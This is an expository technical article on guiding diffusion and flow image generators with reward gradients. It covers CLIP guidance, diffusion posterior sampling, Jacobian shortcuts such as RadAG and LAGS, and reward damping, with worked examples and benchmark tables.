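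These tools all used diffusion models trained on ImageNet, and no setting could remove the resulting bias. Mullis warned users that the output would skew heavily towards ImageNet. Prompts for ImageNet classes worked very well, but other prompts could need their own guidance, smoothness and range weights.

### GLIDE's comparison

In December 2021, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, which soon replaced it. They tested both on GLIDE, a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model that takes the caption as an input. For CLIP guidance, they used the gradient of a new CLIP model whose image encoder they had trained on noisy images. This "noised CLIP" is a noise-conditional classifier for captions, so it needs no clean-image estimate, crops or penalties.

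Nichol and colleagues first compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance using automatic measures. As they increased the guidance strength, classifier-free guidance gave the better trade-off between precision and recall, and between FID and another measure of image quality. But CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, much further for a given FID. They suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model used for scoring. The scoring model was a different network from the guiding model, but it was a weak held-out test because the two had the same training objective and overlapping training data.

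To check, they asked people to compare pairs of images, with 1,000 comparisons for realism and 1,000 for the match with the caption. Each method used the guidance strength that people had preferred in an earlier round. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| Noised CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
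| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

These ratings imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for the match with the caption, so the CLIP score had ranked the two methods in the wrong order. People would still prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance about 69% of the time for the caption match, but only 52% for realism. The experiment shows that CLIP scored images made with its own gradient too highly, but not how much of the excess came from adversarial patterns and how much from other causes, such as a crude but legible rendering of the prompt.

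Nichol and colleagues also compared a noised CLIP with Crowson's notebook, using ImageNet diffusion models for both. Their version used none of the notebook's crops or penalties, and they judged its images equal or better. They took this as evidence that the crops and penalties mostly compensated for a CLIP that had never been trained on noisy or blurry images. This is a reasonable reading, but the two setups differed in more than the CLIP model. The notebook guided a 256 × 256 model directly, while Nichol and colleagues guided a 64 × 64 model and then enlarged the result with a separate diffusion model.

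Crowson and colleagues later got the opposite ranking. They asked people to rate how well images matched 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5, using the small GLIDE model that OpenAI had released. CLIP-guided GLIDE averaged 3.3 and classifier-free GLIDE 2.3, while VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6. Crowson's team chose the prompts, many of which asked for paintings or drawings, and OpenAI had trained the small model on filtered data without people in it. Two experiments are too few to establish why the rankings differed, but both results would make sense if CLIP guidance helps most when CLIP has learned things that the generator hasn't.

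### After the generator learned captions

CLIP's gradient added much less once a large generator had been trained on captions. GLIDE took 15 seconds per image on an A100 GPU. The hosted version of Mullis's tool, afiaka87's *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, typically finished within six minutes, and its page recommended "much faster and more reliable" GLIDE models instead. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) groups GLIDE with DALL-E 2 and Imagen, which followed in 2022 and also took the caption as an input. In August 2022, Stable Diffusion made this kind of generator available on home computers.

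Some people continued to use CLIP guidance. The demo *k-diffusion*, by nightmareai, applied it to a latent diffusion model and ran slowly because of the gradient calculation. In 2023, Crowson started a rewrite of the original method. It still averaged over 32 random crops per CLIP model at each step. It also still limited the guidance, but when the guidance was too large, it shortened the sampler's step instead of scaling down the gradient.

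Reward guidance today still uses several techniques from the notebooks. People average a reward over altered copies of the image, penalize images that depart from ordinary pictures, and combine several reward models. The most important technique they kept is the clean-image estimate, which lets any reward model trained on finished images guide a noisy sample without retraining.

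## How can a reward trained on clean images guide a noisy sample?

The standard way to guide a noisy sample with a reward trained on clean images is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022). Like the CLIP notebooks, DPS scores the clean-image estimate x̂_0 instead of the noisy sample, but without their blends, crops or penalties. Chung's team designed it to restore damaged photographs, and other researchers later replaced the restoration error with rewards.

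### Restoring a damaged photograph

An inverse problem is to recover an original image x_0 from a measurement y = A(x_0) + noise. In deblurring, A is the blur. Many sharp images fit the same blurred one, so the aim is to sample from the plausible ones. As in classifier guidance, this requires adding ∇ log p_t(y | x_t) to the ordinary score.

If the measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the measurement given a clean image, log p(y | x_0), is −‖y − A(x_0)‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant. For a noisy sample, the measurement probability is again an average over possible clean images and has no formula, so Chung and colleagues used p(y | x̂_0) instead, which introduces some bias. A deblurring step then follows the usual order of a guided step. The sampler computes ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖², the squared distance between the photograph and a blurred x̂_0, and backpropagates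 it to x_t. It takes the ordinary random DDPM step and then subtracts the gradient times a step size ζ_t.

Most earlier diffusion methods assumed a linear A and a noiseless measurement. DPS only requires A to be differentiable, so Chung and colleagues could also apply it to nonlinear problems such as phase retrieval, where the measurement records the magnitudes of an image's Fourier components but not their phases. On face images with a Gaussian blur, DPS had an FID of 44.05, against 74.92 for DDRM, a diffusion method for linear problems.

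The formula for p(y | x_0) suggests a step size that depends on σ. Chung and colleagues instead used

ζ_t = ζ′ / ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖

with a constant ζ′. The gradient of a squared length is twice the length times the gradient of the length, so the division cancels the length and the push becomes 2ζ′ ∇‖y − A(x̂_0)‖. With a fixed step size, the push would shrink tenfold if the error did. With this rule it doesn't, so the sampler keeps correcting small errors late in the run. But σ has dropped out, and with it the link between the step size and how far the measurement deserves trust. ζ′ has to be tuned by hand: too small a value gives pictures that don't match the measurement, and too large a value gives saturated, noisy ones.

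Reward guidance replaces −‖y − A(x̂_0)‖² with r(x̂_0). In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the target as p(x_0) exp(−loss), which is the tilted distribution with λr = −loss. The loss compares a network's output with the desired output. To control where an object appears, for instance, the network is an object detector and the loss measures the error in the predicted class and bounding box. People call this approach training-free guidance because the detector needs no training on noisy images.

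A general reward has no measurement error to divide by, so the step size must be set another way. Shen and colleagues multiplied the gradient g by η‖ε̂‖ / ‖g‖², where η is a constant and ε̂ is the noise estimate. The resulting step has length η‖ε̂‖ / ‖g‖, so for a given ‖ε̂‖, a smaller gradient produces a longer step.

### Three factors in one gradient

For a model that works on latents, the chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

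g = Jᵀ Bᵀ ∇r

The rightmost factor, ∇r, is the reward gradient. It is the same size as the image and gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the reward. Next, Bᵀ, the transpose of the decoder's matrix of derivatives, turns this pixel gradient into a gradient for the clean latent. Then Jᵀ, the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian, turns that into a gradient for the noisy latent.

Backpropagation computes the product Jᵀ∇r without forming J, by working backwards through the network one layer at a time. A 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 numbers, so J for a pixel model of that size would have nearly 39 billion entries.

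In flow matching, x̂_0 = x_t − t v, where v is the predicted velocity, so J = I − t ∂v/∂x_t. The identity matrix I is the effect of moving the sample while v stays fixed. The second term comes from the resulting change in v, and only this term requires a backward pass through the generator.

### The Jacobian is a covariance

For an ideal denoiser, J has a simple meaning. The clean-image estimate is the average ∫ x_0 p(x_0 | x_t) dx_0, in which only p(x_0 | x_t) depends on x_t. The gradient of p(x_0 | x_t) is p(x_0 | x_t) times the gradient of its logarithm, and by Bayes' rule

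∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The first term on the right is (a_t x_0 − x_t) / s_t². The second is the score, (a_t x̂_0 − x_t) / s_t². Their difference is (a_t / s_t²)(x_0 − x̂_0), and putting it back into the average gives

J = (a_t / s_t²) E[x_0 (x_0 − x̂_0)ᵀ | x_t] = (a_t / s_t²) Cov[x_0 | x_t]

So the Jacobian is proportional to the covariance of the clean images possible given x_t. The variance along a direction in image space is large if those images differ along it and near zero if they don't.

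Adding λg to the score moves the clean-image estimate by λ s_t² g / a_t. Substitute the covariance for J (leaving out the decoder) and the factors cancel:

change in x̂_0 = λ Cov[x_0 | x_t] ∇r

Halfway through generating a portrait, the head's position may be settled while the hair colour is still undecided. A reward gradient that points toward both darker hair and a head further to the left will then mostly darken the hair. The covariance also links pixels that vary together. If the left and right eyes always match in the possible portraits, a gradient that points toward darkening only the left eye will end up darkening both.

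If the possible clean images follow a Gaussian distribution and the reward is linear, this shift is exact, because multiplying a Gaussian by exp(λ∇r · x_0) moves its mean by λ times its covariance times ∇r. Real rewards, however, are nonlinear. Kim's formula for the gradient of the expected reward contains the covariance of x_0 with r(x_0), and DPS in effect replaces r in that formula with its linear approximation at x̂_0. This works well when the possible clean images are close together but badly when they are far apart.

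In the simplest numerical case, the image is a single number, x_0 ~ N(0, 1), and a_t² = s_t² = 0.5. The noisy sample x_t then also has variance 1, so x̂_0 = a_t x_t = 0.707 x_t, and its derivative with respect to x_t is 0.707. Multiplying the posterior variance, 1 / (1 + a_t² / s_t²) = 0.5, by a_t / s_t² = 1.414 also gives 0.707.

If the data have variance V instead of 1, the same calculation gives

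J = a_t V / (a_t² V + s_t²)

For a second pixel pattern, along which real images hardly vary (V = 0.01), J is 0.014 at the same noise level. This is about fifty times smaller, so the pattern would receive almost none of the guidance. As the noise disappears, J rises towards 1 / a_t along any direction in which the data vary and stays near zero along directions in which they don't. Late in sampling, J therefore acts roughly as a filter that passes changes real images can undergo and blocks the rest.

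Shen and colleagues used the covariance to bound how fast guidance reduces a loss. Under smoothness assumptions, one gradient step cuts the loss by at least a fraction proportional to the square of the covariance's smallest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the least uncertain direction. For images this is probably close to zero, so the guarantee is weak, but it covers the worst case, in which the whole loss depends on that direction. When they guided an ImageNet model with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, the loss oscillated at high noise and then fell quickly. The step size in their bound is proportional to a_t, as are most of the guidance weights chosen for FreeDoM, an earlier method.

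### The cost of the backward pass

A guided sampler must either store every layer's output for the backward pass or recompute it. Recomputing, known as gradient checkpointing, saves memory but takes more time.

In *RadAG*, Jeon and Kim (2026) timed DPS with PickScore as the reward on FLUX.2-klein, a four-step image generator. They used 512 × 512 images, gradient checkpointing and an RTX A6000 GPU. The table gives seconds per image for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions.

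| Stage | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, forward | 0.52 | 1.11 |
| Decoder and reward model, forward | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Decoder and reward model, backward | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Generator, backward | 1.13 | 2.36 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Total | 2.75 | 4.66 |

Without guidance, the smaller model took 0.61 seconds. The backward pass through the generator took about twice as long as the forward pass and accounted for the largest share of the total time, 41% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger. A method that avoids this pass could save at most those percentages here, since the reward model and decoder still have to run in both directions.

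Memory can be the harder limit. DPS on the 4B model peaked at 35.1 GiB for a batch of four images, while a gradient-free search method that tried five candidates at every step peaked at 13.2 GiB. Huang and colleagues needed about 48 GB to backpropagate through a model derived from the larger FLUX.1-dev, also at 512 × 512.

### Treating the Jacobian as the identity

The shortcut that takes the least compute is to leave J out. The program computes the reward gradient at x̂_0, which requires only the reward model and the decoder, and applies it to the noisy sample as if J were the identity matrix.

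*FlowChef* (Patel, Wen and colleagues, 2025) drops the Jacobian for rectified flows, which are flow-matching models with nearly straight sampling paths. Patel calls this gradient skipping. *FlowDPS* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2025) derives almost the same update in a different way. It splits each flow step into a clean-image estimate and a noise estimate, moves the clean-image estimate to fit the measurement, and mixes it with the noise again. It can also replace part of the estimated noise with fresh noise. Without fresh noise, moving the clean-image estimate x̂_0 by d moves the next sample by a_u d, so the two methods differ mainly in guidance strength, as Huang and colleagues point out. Manifold-preserving guidance also drops the Jacobian, and adds a projection that keeps the estimate realistic.

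With an ideal denoiser, the shortcut still doesn't lower the reward, to first order. Moving x_t a small distance along ∇r changes x̂_0 in proportion to J∇r, and so changes the reward in proportion to ∇rᵀJ∇r. This can't be negative, because J is a positive multiple of a covariance matrix. But the shortcut omits the filtering by J, so it treats every pixel as equally uncertain and unrelated to every other pixel.

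An unfiltered push does little harm early in sampling, but a late one can leave a pattern because too few steps remain to remove it. In the Gaussian example with V = 0.01, when a_t² = s_t² = 0.5, only 1.4% of a push along the settled direction reaches the next clean-image estimate, since the denoiser removes the rest as noise. Near the end of sampling, at s_t = 0.05, 80% reaches it.

Straight paths are only a partial defence. In the supplement to *FlowChef*, Patel and colleagues analyse guidance towards a reference image and derive

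dE/dt = −4sE + 2eᵀϵ

Here e is the difference between x̂_0 and the reference, E is its squared length, s is the guidance strength and ϵ is the total error from curved or random paths. Time in this equation runs in the direction of sampling. Without ϵ, e would shrink exponentially. Straight paths should keep ϵ small and make x̂_0 a good prediction of the finished image, but they don't make J the identity. Suppose a flow carries noise with standard deviation 1 along perfectly straight lines to data with standard deviation 0.01. Halfway there, moving the sample by 1 moves the endpoint by only 0.02.

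Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, took the shortcut much further. They searched for initial noise that would make a video model of a robot's surroundings show a specified mishap, such as a spill. The exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, often around 50 of them, which takes a lot of memory and can make the gradient vanish. They replaced this backward pass through the steps with a constant times the gradient at the finished video. Because the search could then drift to noise unlike the model's training noise, they added penalties that kept the noise's length, correlations and frequency spectrum close to those of ordinary Gaussian noise. With this search, the share of real failures that the video model revealed rose from 54% to 94%. The result shows that a crude gradient can be enough for a search, at least when penalties keep the noise realistic.

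### When the Jacobian can be dropped

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing one guidance method with and without the Jacobian. Their method predicts the finished image with a flow map, a network trained to do this in one evaluation, so the Jacobian is the flow map's rather than the denoiser's. The two Jacobians have a similar filtering effect. Huang and colleagues prove that if the data lie exactly on a smooth surface, the flow map's Jacobian removes every part of the reward gradient that points off the surface.

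For restoration, including the Jacobian made little difference. On motion-blurred photographs of dogs, pixel accuracy (PSNR) was 27.4 dB with the Jacobian and 27.3 dB without it, while FID was slightly better without it, at 23.1 against 24.4. For human-preference rewards, the Jacobian clearly helped. It raised the GenEval score from 0.766 to 0.800 at 100 network evaluations, and the version with the Jacobian still scored 0.770 with only 20. These counts exclude backward passes, but even if each backward pass takes as much compute as two evaluations, the 20-evaluation run uses much less compute than 100 evaluations.

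Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to which images each reward favors most. A restoration loss is lowest at the original photograph, a real image, while a preference model may give its highest scores to inputs that are not realistic images. The form of the gradient probably matters too. For deblurring, the gradient with respect to x̂_0 is the remaining error blurred once more, so it contains almost no fine speckle for the Jacobian to remove, whereas the gradient of a large neural network gets no similar smoothing.

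The published methods are harder to compare. In the same motion-deblurring test, FlowDPS had a PSNR of 26.1 and FlowChef 26.8, while DPS, which keeps the Jacobian, had only 16.7. The Jacobian can't explain DPS's low score, since Huang and colleagues' version with one scored 27.4. DPS also used a constant guidance weight and a less accurate prediction of the finished image. In a style-transfer example, where the reward was again a neural network, DPS failed to pick up the style and FlowChef left visible artefacts.

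### Estimating the product with a second forward pass

LAGS, another 2026 method, keeps the Jacobian but avoids the backward pass through the generator. As Jeon and Kim describe it, LAGS estimates the effect of J from the difference between two score evaluations. In terms of clean-image estimates, the calculation is

J∇r ≈ [x̂_0(x_t + δ∇r) − x̂_0(x_t)] / δ

for a small number δ. The program computes ∇r at the clean-image estimate, moves the noisy sample slightly in that direction, runs the network again and measures how far the estimate moved. In the Gaussian example, where x̂_0 is 0.707 x_t, this gives 0.707∇r for any δ.

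The formula gives J∇r, whereas backpropagation gives Jᵀ∇r. The two are equal for an ideal denoiser, because its Jacobian is proportional to a covariance matrix, which is symmetric. A trained network's Jacobian is only approximately symmetric, so LAGS has some error. The choice of δ can add more error. If δ is too large, the network's response is no longer close to linear, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. However, the generator needs one extra forward pass instead of a backward pass that takes about twice as long, and it doesn't need to store intermediate results.

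### Stopping at one attention block

In November 2026, Jeon and Kim proposed a different compromise, reward-adversarial attention guidance (RadAG). It computes an exact gradient but stops partway back through the generator. Image transformers divide the picture into patches and process them in a series of blocks. In each block, numbers called attention logits determine how much every patch draws on every other patch. RadAG changes the logits of one late block:

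1. Run the generator once, keep a copy of the input to the chosen block, and compute the reward of the clean-image estimate.
2. Backpropagate from the reward only as far as that block's logits.
3. Shift the logits in the direction that lowers the reward, and rerun the generator from that block onwards to get a deliberately worse prediction v_adv.
4. Take the ordinary sampling step with v + w(v − v_adv) in place of the velocity v.

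Step 4 has the form of classifier-free guidance, with the low-reward prediction replacing the prediction without a prompt. RadAG adds no gradient to the noisy sample, so it never needs the denoiser Jacobian. Jeon and Kim prove that if a small change to the logits lowers the reward by Δ, step 4 raises the reward of the clean-image estimate by about wΔ. But they used larger changes, with a root-mean-square shift of up to 5 in the 4B model's logits and 10 in the 9B model's. A shift of 5 in one logit multiplies that patch's weight relative to the others by about 150. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

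RadAG was tested on FLUX.2-klein with 5,000 captions from the COCO image collection, using either PickScore or the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. It had the highest target reward of all the methods compared, for both rewards and both model sizes. It also took 30% to 65% less time than the other reward-based methods, with the largest difference against the five-candidate search. Compared with DPS, it took 30% less time on the 4B model and 40% less on the 9B model. Its backward pass through the generator was 6.1 times faster than in DPS on the 4B model and 6.5 times faster on the 9B model, because it covered only the last 4 of 25 blocks and the last 5 of 32, respectively.

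The table compares RadAG with DPS on four generators, with PickScore as the reward.

| Generator | Steps | Unguided | DPS | RadAG | DPS, seconds | RadAG, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | 4 | 22.89 | 23.03 | 25.29 | 2.75 | 1.91 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 4 | 23.07 | 23.21 | 25.48 | 4.66 | 2.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 25 | 22.05 | 23.31 | 25.27 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| SDXL | 25 | 22.43 | 24.69 | 24.56 | 40.0 | 39.4 |

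DPS barely raised the reward in four steps but did much better in 25, so FLUX.2-klein, which uses four, is an unfavourable test for it. The strongest competing method on FLUX.2-klein was NoiseTilt, which applies the reward gradient through the sampler's random noise. It scored 24.95 on the smaller model in 3.29 seconds. On Stable Diffusion 3, FreeDoM scored higher than RadAG, at 25.59, but took 17.1 seconds.

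SDXL has a different architecture, a U-Net, which shrinks the image's internal representation and then enlarges it again. RadAG worked best at the U-Net's middle block, but it saved almost no time because the gradient has to pass through the whole enlarging half to reach that block.

Held-out rewards suggest that guidance on FLUX.2-klein improved more than the target reward. With PickScore guidance on the 4B model, ImageReward rose from 1.07 to 1.20, compared with 1.09 for DPS. Stopping earlier in the backward pass also helped. When Jeon and Kim moved the chosen block further from the output, so that the exact gradient crossed 13 blocks instead of 4, PickScore fell from 25.29 to 24.51 and the time per image rose from 1.86 to 2.45 seconds. This comparison is better evidence about which attention layers are useful to change than about the value of the full Jacobian.

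RadAG doesn't save memory. Its peak on the 4B model was 35.8 GiB, slightly above that of DPS, probably because the decoder and reward model set the peak in both methods. The time savings matter more for video, where the generator is a larger share of the work. To make clips loop smoothly, Jeon and Kim used a reward for matching the first and last frames. Each video took 374 seconds without guidance, 561 with RadAG, and 1,911 with an existing method that backpropagates through the whole generator up to seven times per step. RadAG matched the frames more closely than the existing method, though its videos followed their prompts slightly less well.

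## Do guided samples follow the distribution they are meant to follow?

Guided samples generally don't follow the tilted distribution. Sampling from it requires guidance by the gradient of the value function, V_t(x_t) = log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t], but diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) uses the gradient of λ r(x̂_0). The two gradients differ most early in sampling, and later steps don't always correct the early errors.

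### The Jensen gap

DPS uses the reward of the average image, which differs from the average reward. The difference is called the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, which gives the gap's sign when the reward function curves the same way everywhere.

Suppose again that the data set contains only −1 and +1, equally often, and let the reward be x_0². Every finished sample has a reward of 1, so the tilted distribution equals the original one and the correct guidance is zero. But at high noise x̂_0 is close to 0, and so is its reward, so DPS follows the gradient of x̂_0² away from 0. The possible outcomes have variance 1 − x̂_0², so by the covariance formula for the guided estimate, DPS moves x̂_0 by 2λ x̂_0 (1 − x̂_0²). With λ = 1 and x̂_0 = 0.5, the estimate rises to 1.25, which is larger than any value in the data.

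A reward for sharpness would have a similar effect on photographs. At high noise, the clean-image estimate is blurry even if every image that sampling could produce from that point is sharp, so DPS applies guidance to reduce blur that would have disappeared without it.

*Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) splits the approximation into two steps. The first replaces log E[exp(λr)] with λ E[r], which loses the extra weight that the exponential gives to rare, high-reward outcomes. The second replaces E[r(x_0)] with r(x̂_0), which treats the reward as linear around x̂_0. In the ±1 example, the whole error comes from the second step because all outcomes have the same reward, while with a linear reward it all comes from the first.

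Yu and colleagues also bound the distance between the guided distribution and the tilted one. The part of the bound that comes from the local approximation shrinks as the reward gets smoother and as x_t leaves less uncertainty about the clean sample. This is only an upper bound, so the error can be small even when the bound is large.

### Allowing for more than one outcome

An obvious correction is to treat the possible clean images as a cloud around x̂_0 and not as a single point. Song, Vahdat and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, introduced a method of this kind, called ΠGDM, for restoring damaged images. Assume that the clean image given x_t is Gaussian with mean x̂_0 and variance v_t in every direction, and that the measurement is y = A x_0 plus noise of standard deviation σ, where A is a matrix. Then y given x_t is also Gaussian, with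 mean A x̂_0 and covariance v_t A Aᵀ + σ² I, and the guidance term is

Jᵀ Aᵀ (v_t A Aᵀ + σ² I)⁻¹ (y − A x̂_0)

Setting v_t = 0 gives the DPS approximation, before any hand-tuning of the step size. If A reads off one pixel, with σ = 0.1 and v_t = 0.5, the DPS formula multiplies the mismatch y − x̂_0 by 100, while ΠGDM multiplies it by about 2. The measurement is precise, but x̂_0 is still a rough guess, so a large mismatch is expected and calls for only a mild correction. As the diffusion noise falls, v_t shrinks and the two weights converge.

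The user chooses the value of v_t, as *Consistency Model is an Effective Posterior Sample Approximation for Diffusion Inverse Solvers* (2024) points out, and the real distribution of possible images is not Gaussian. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) counts both the single-point and Gaussian approximations as sources of irreducible error. Some methods avoid both approximations, but they are exact only in the limit and need many more network evaluations, because they run a reverse diffusion to generate each possible clean image.

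ΠGDM's formula also needs a linear measurement. For general losses, *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023) replaces the formula with random draws. It draws n images from a Gaussian around x̂_0, computes the reward of each, and uses the gradient

∇ log [(1/n) Σ exp(λ r(x̂_0 + √v_t z_i))]

where each z_i is standard Gaussian noise.

Shen and colleagues accept that this works in one dimension but object that it fails for images. A Gaussian with many independent coordinates puts nearly all its probability on a thin shell around its centre. For a 256 × 256 colour picture, which has 196,608 numbers, a draw's distance from x̂_0 averages about 443√v_t, with a standard deviation of about 0.7√v_t. Each draw looks like the blurry estimate with static added. The clean images that could have produced x_t differ from x̂_0 in ways that change many pixels together,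 such as a sharper edge or a different hair colour, and the draws are very unlikely to include any of them. Averaging over the draws may still smooth the reward's gradient, but it doesn't estimate V_t.

A fixed spread can leave the gradient wrong even in one dimension. In the ±1 example, setting v_t = 1 makes the average reward of the draws x̂_0² + 1, which is correct at x̂_0 = 0, but its gradient is still 2x̂_0, as in DPS. The true variance falls as x̂_0 moves away from 0, which cancels the rise in x̂_0², whereas a constant v_t leaves that rise in place.

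### What happens with genuine draws

Dandapanthula and Boffi found that guided samples still don't follow the tilted distribution even when the draws are true samples of the clean image given x_t. They averaged exp(λr) over k draws and took the gradient of the logarithm of this average. For any finite k this gradient is biased, because the logarithm of a random average is too low on average. Taking shorter sampling steps doesn't remove the bias, although the random errors of individual draws cancel out over many steps.

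With one draw, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and guidance follows the gradient of λ times the reward of that draw. If the data are Gaussian and the reward is quadratic, the average of this gradient is exactly the DPS gradient. The expected value of −(x_0 − c)² given x_t is −(x̂_0 − c)² minus the variance of x_0, and for Gaussian data the variance is the same for every x_t, so it drops out of the gradient. The analysis of one-draw guidance therefore applies to DPS too. (The two differ in the ±1 example, where the variance does depend on x_t. With the reward x_0², every genuine draw scores 1 and the average reward has no gradient, which is correct.)

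Take data from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward −(x − 3)². Multiplying exp(−x²/2) by exp(−λ(x − 3)²) and completing the square gives the tilted distribution, a Gaussian with variance 1 / (1 + 2λ) whose mean has moved a fraction 2λ / (1 + 2λ) of the way from 0 to 3. Dandapanthula and Boffi solved the equations of guided sampling for the same problem. The guided samples are also Gaussian, but their variance is exp(−2λ), and their mean moves by the fraction

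2√λ exp(−λ) ∫₀^√λ exp(u²) du

The table gives the numbers for three guidance strengths.

| λ | Mean, tilted | Mean, guided | Variance, tilted | Variance, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.23 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.62 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |

At λ = 1, the mean of the guided samples overshoots 3, the point where the reward is highest. Their average reward is still higher than the tilted distribution's (−0.19 versus −1.33) because they are so tightly packed, but their KL divergence from the original data is also higher (5.8 versus 2.2). Since the tilted distribution is the optimal trade-off between the two, guided sampling gains too much reward by moving too far from the original data. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, and it can happen even when the reward has no flaw, as in this example with a quadratic reward and Gaussian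 data.

More draws help very little. With k draws, guidance follows a weighted average of their gradients, with weights proportional to exp(λr). At best, all the weight falls on a single draw, and the most extreme of k Gaussian draws is only about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to prove that going from one draw to k moves the finished samples by at most a constant times √(log k). For example, doubling the limit for 8 draws would take 4,096 draws.

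Reducing λ doesn't work either. In the example, λ = 0.55 gives the right variance but a mean of 2.32, while λ = 0.44 gives the right mean but a variance of 0.41.

### Reward damping

In the Gaussian case the right correction can be worked out exactly. Given x_t, the clean sample is Gaussian with mean x̂_0 and variance v_t, so the expectation in the value function is a Gaussian integral:

V_t(x_t) = −λ(x̂_0 − c)² / (1 + 2λ v_t) + a term that doesn't depend on x_t

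DPS follows the gradient of −λ(x̂_0 − c)². The exact guidance points the same way but is weaker by the factor 1 + 2λ v_t. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore replace λ at each noise level with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ v_t), where v_t = σ² s_t² / (a_t² σ² + s_t²)

and σ² is the variance of the data. They call this reward damping. In the example with λ = 1, the weight starts at a third and rises to 1 as the noise disappears, and the guided samples then follow the tilted distribution exactly. It takes no extra computation.

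Damping and ΠGDM give the same λ_t for the reward −λ(x − c)². This reward is the log-probability of measuring c when the measurement noise has variance 1 / (2λ), and putting this variance into ΠGDM's formula gives the λ_t used in damping.

The formula depends on the reward's curvature as well as on the data. A linear reward on Gaussian data needs no damping, and a reward that curves upwards needs stronger guidance early on. A neural network's reward presumably curves differently in different places. The variance of images also differs greatly between directions, so no single σ is correct, and Dandapanthula and Boffi treat σ as a setting to tune. The correction does not apply to flow map reward guidance, which predicts the finished image differently and also shrinks the variance too much.

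They tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, and drew possible finished images with a fast auxiliary network called a Diamond map. One reward was the brightness of a circle in the top right corner minus the brightness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing a welder, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance left the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. With ImageReward, ordinary guidance failed to produce the requested scene split between a miner above and below ground.

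These tests are qualitative, with four images per setting and no scores. The settings also differed in more than the damping. Most damped runs had λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, for which the formula gives a weight of 33 at pure noise, 34 at t = 0.5 and 37 at t = 0.2, so guidance was nearly constant at about 34 for most of the sampling process. The main undamped runs had λ = 50 or 100, and additional ones had 30 or 50. The runs with eight draws had λ = 50. Dandapanthula and Boffi also rescaled every gradient to the same length, which the theory doesn't include. The pictures suggest that ordinary guidance was too strong, but they are weak evidence for this schedule. The time saving is clearer, as guided images took 11 to 23 seconds with one draw and 37 to 76 with eight.

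### Choosing between distant modes

Real data usually form separate clusters, called modes, and the tilted distribution changes how many samples fall in each. A mode with a higher reward gets exponentially more samples. The exact guidance term achieves this by pulling noisy samples towards high-reward modes, even distant ones. When guidance is estimated from a few draws, it mostly reflects the reward near those draws, so a distant mode that rarely appears among them hardly affects it, however high its reward.

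Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for an extreme case. The data form two equal clusters on either side of zero, and the reward is 0 for positive samples and −R for negative ones. Under the tilted distribution, a sample is positive with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λR)). But the reward's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump at zero, so guidance has no effect for any finite number of draws, and half the samples are still negative. Best-of-n, which uses only the reward's value, gets a positive sample with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

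In a simulation with λR = 5, 99.3% of samples from the tilted distribution are positive. Guidance alone gave 50.2%, best of two 74.0%, best of four 93.1% and best of eight 99.6%. Best-of-n isn't an exact sampler, though. Matching the tilted distribution's share takes an n of about 7 here and about 2 at λR = 1, and a larger n favours the better mode too much.

A step function is an unfair test of a gradient method, and guidance fails less completely when the reward is smooth. When the reward was a bump centred on 3, guidance did move more samples into the positive cluster. In another simulation, where the data filled 18 squares of a checkerboard and the reward was a broad bump, the guided samples were too spread out because many stayed in low-reward squares. Their total variance was 1.93 with one draw and 1.40 with eight, compared with 0.46 for the tilted distribution. The same approximation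 can therefore make samples too similar within a mode and too spread out across modes.

The only FLUX test with numerical results is also about modes. The prompt asked for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible. The table gives the model's average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

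| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One draw | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight draws | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| One draw, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

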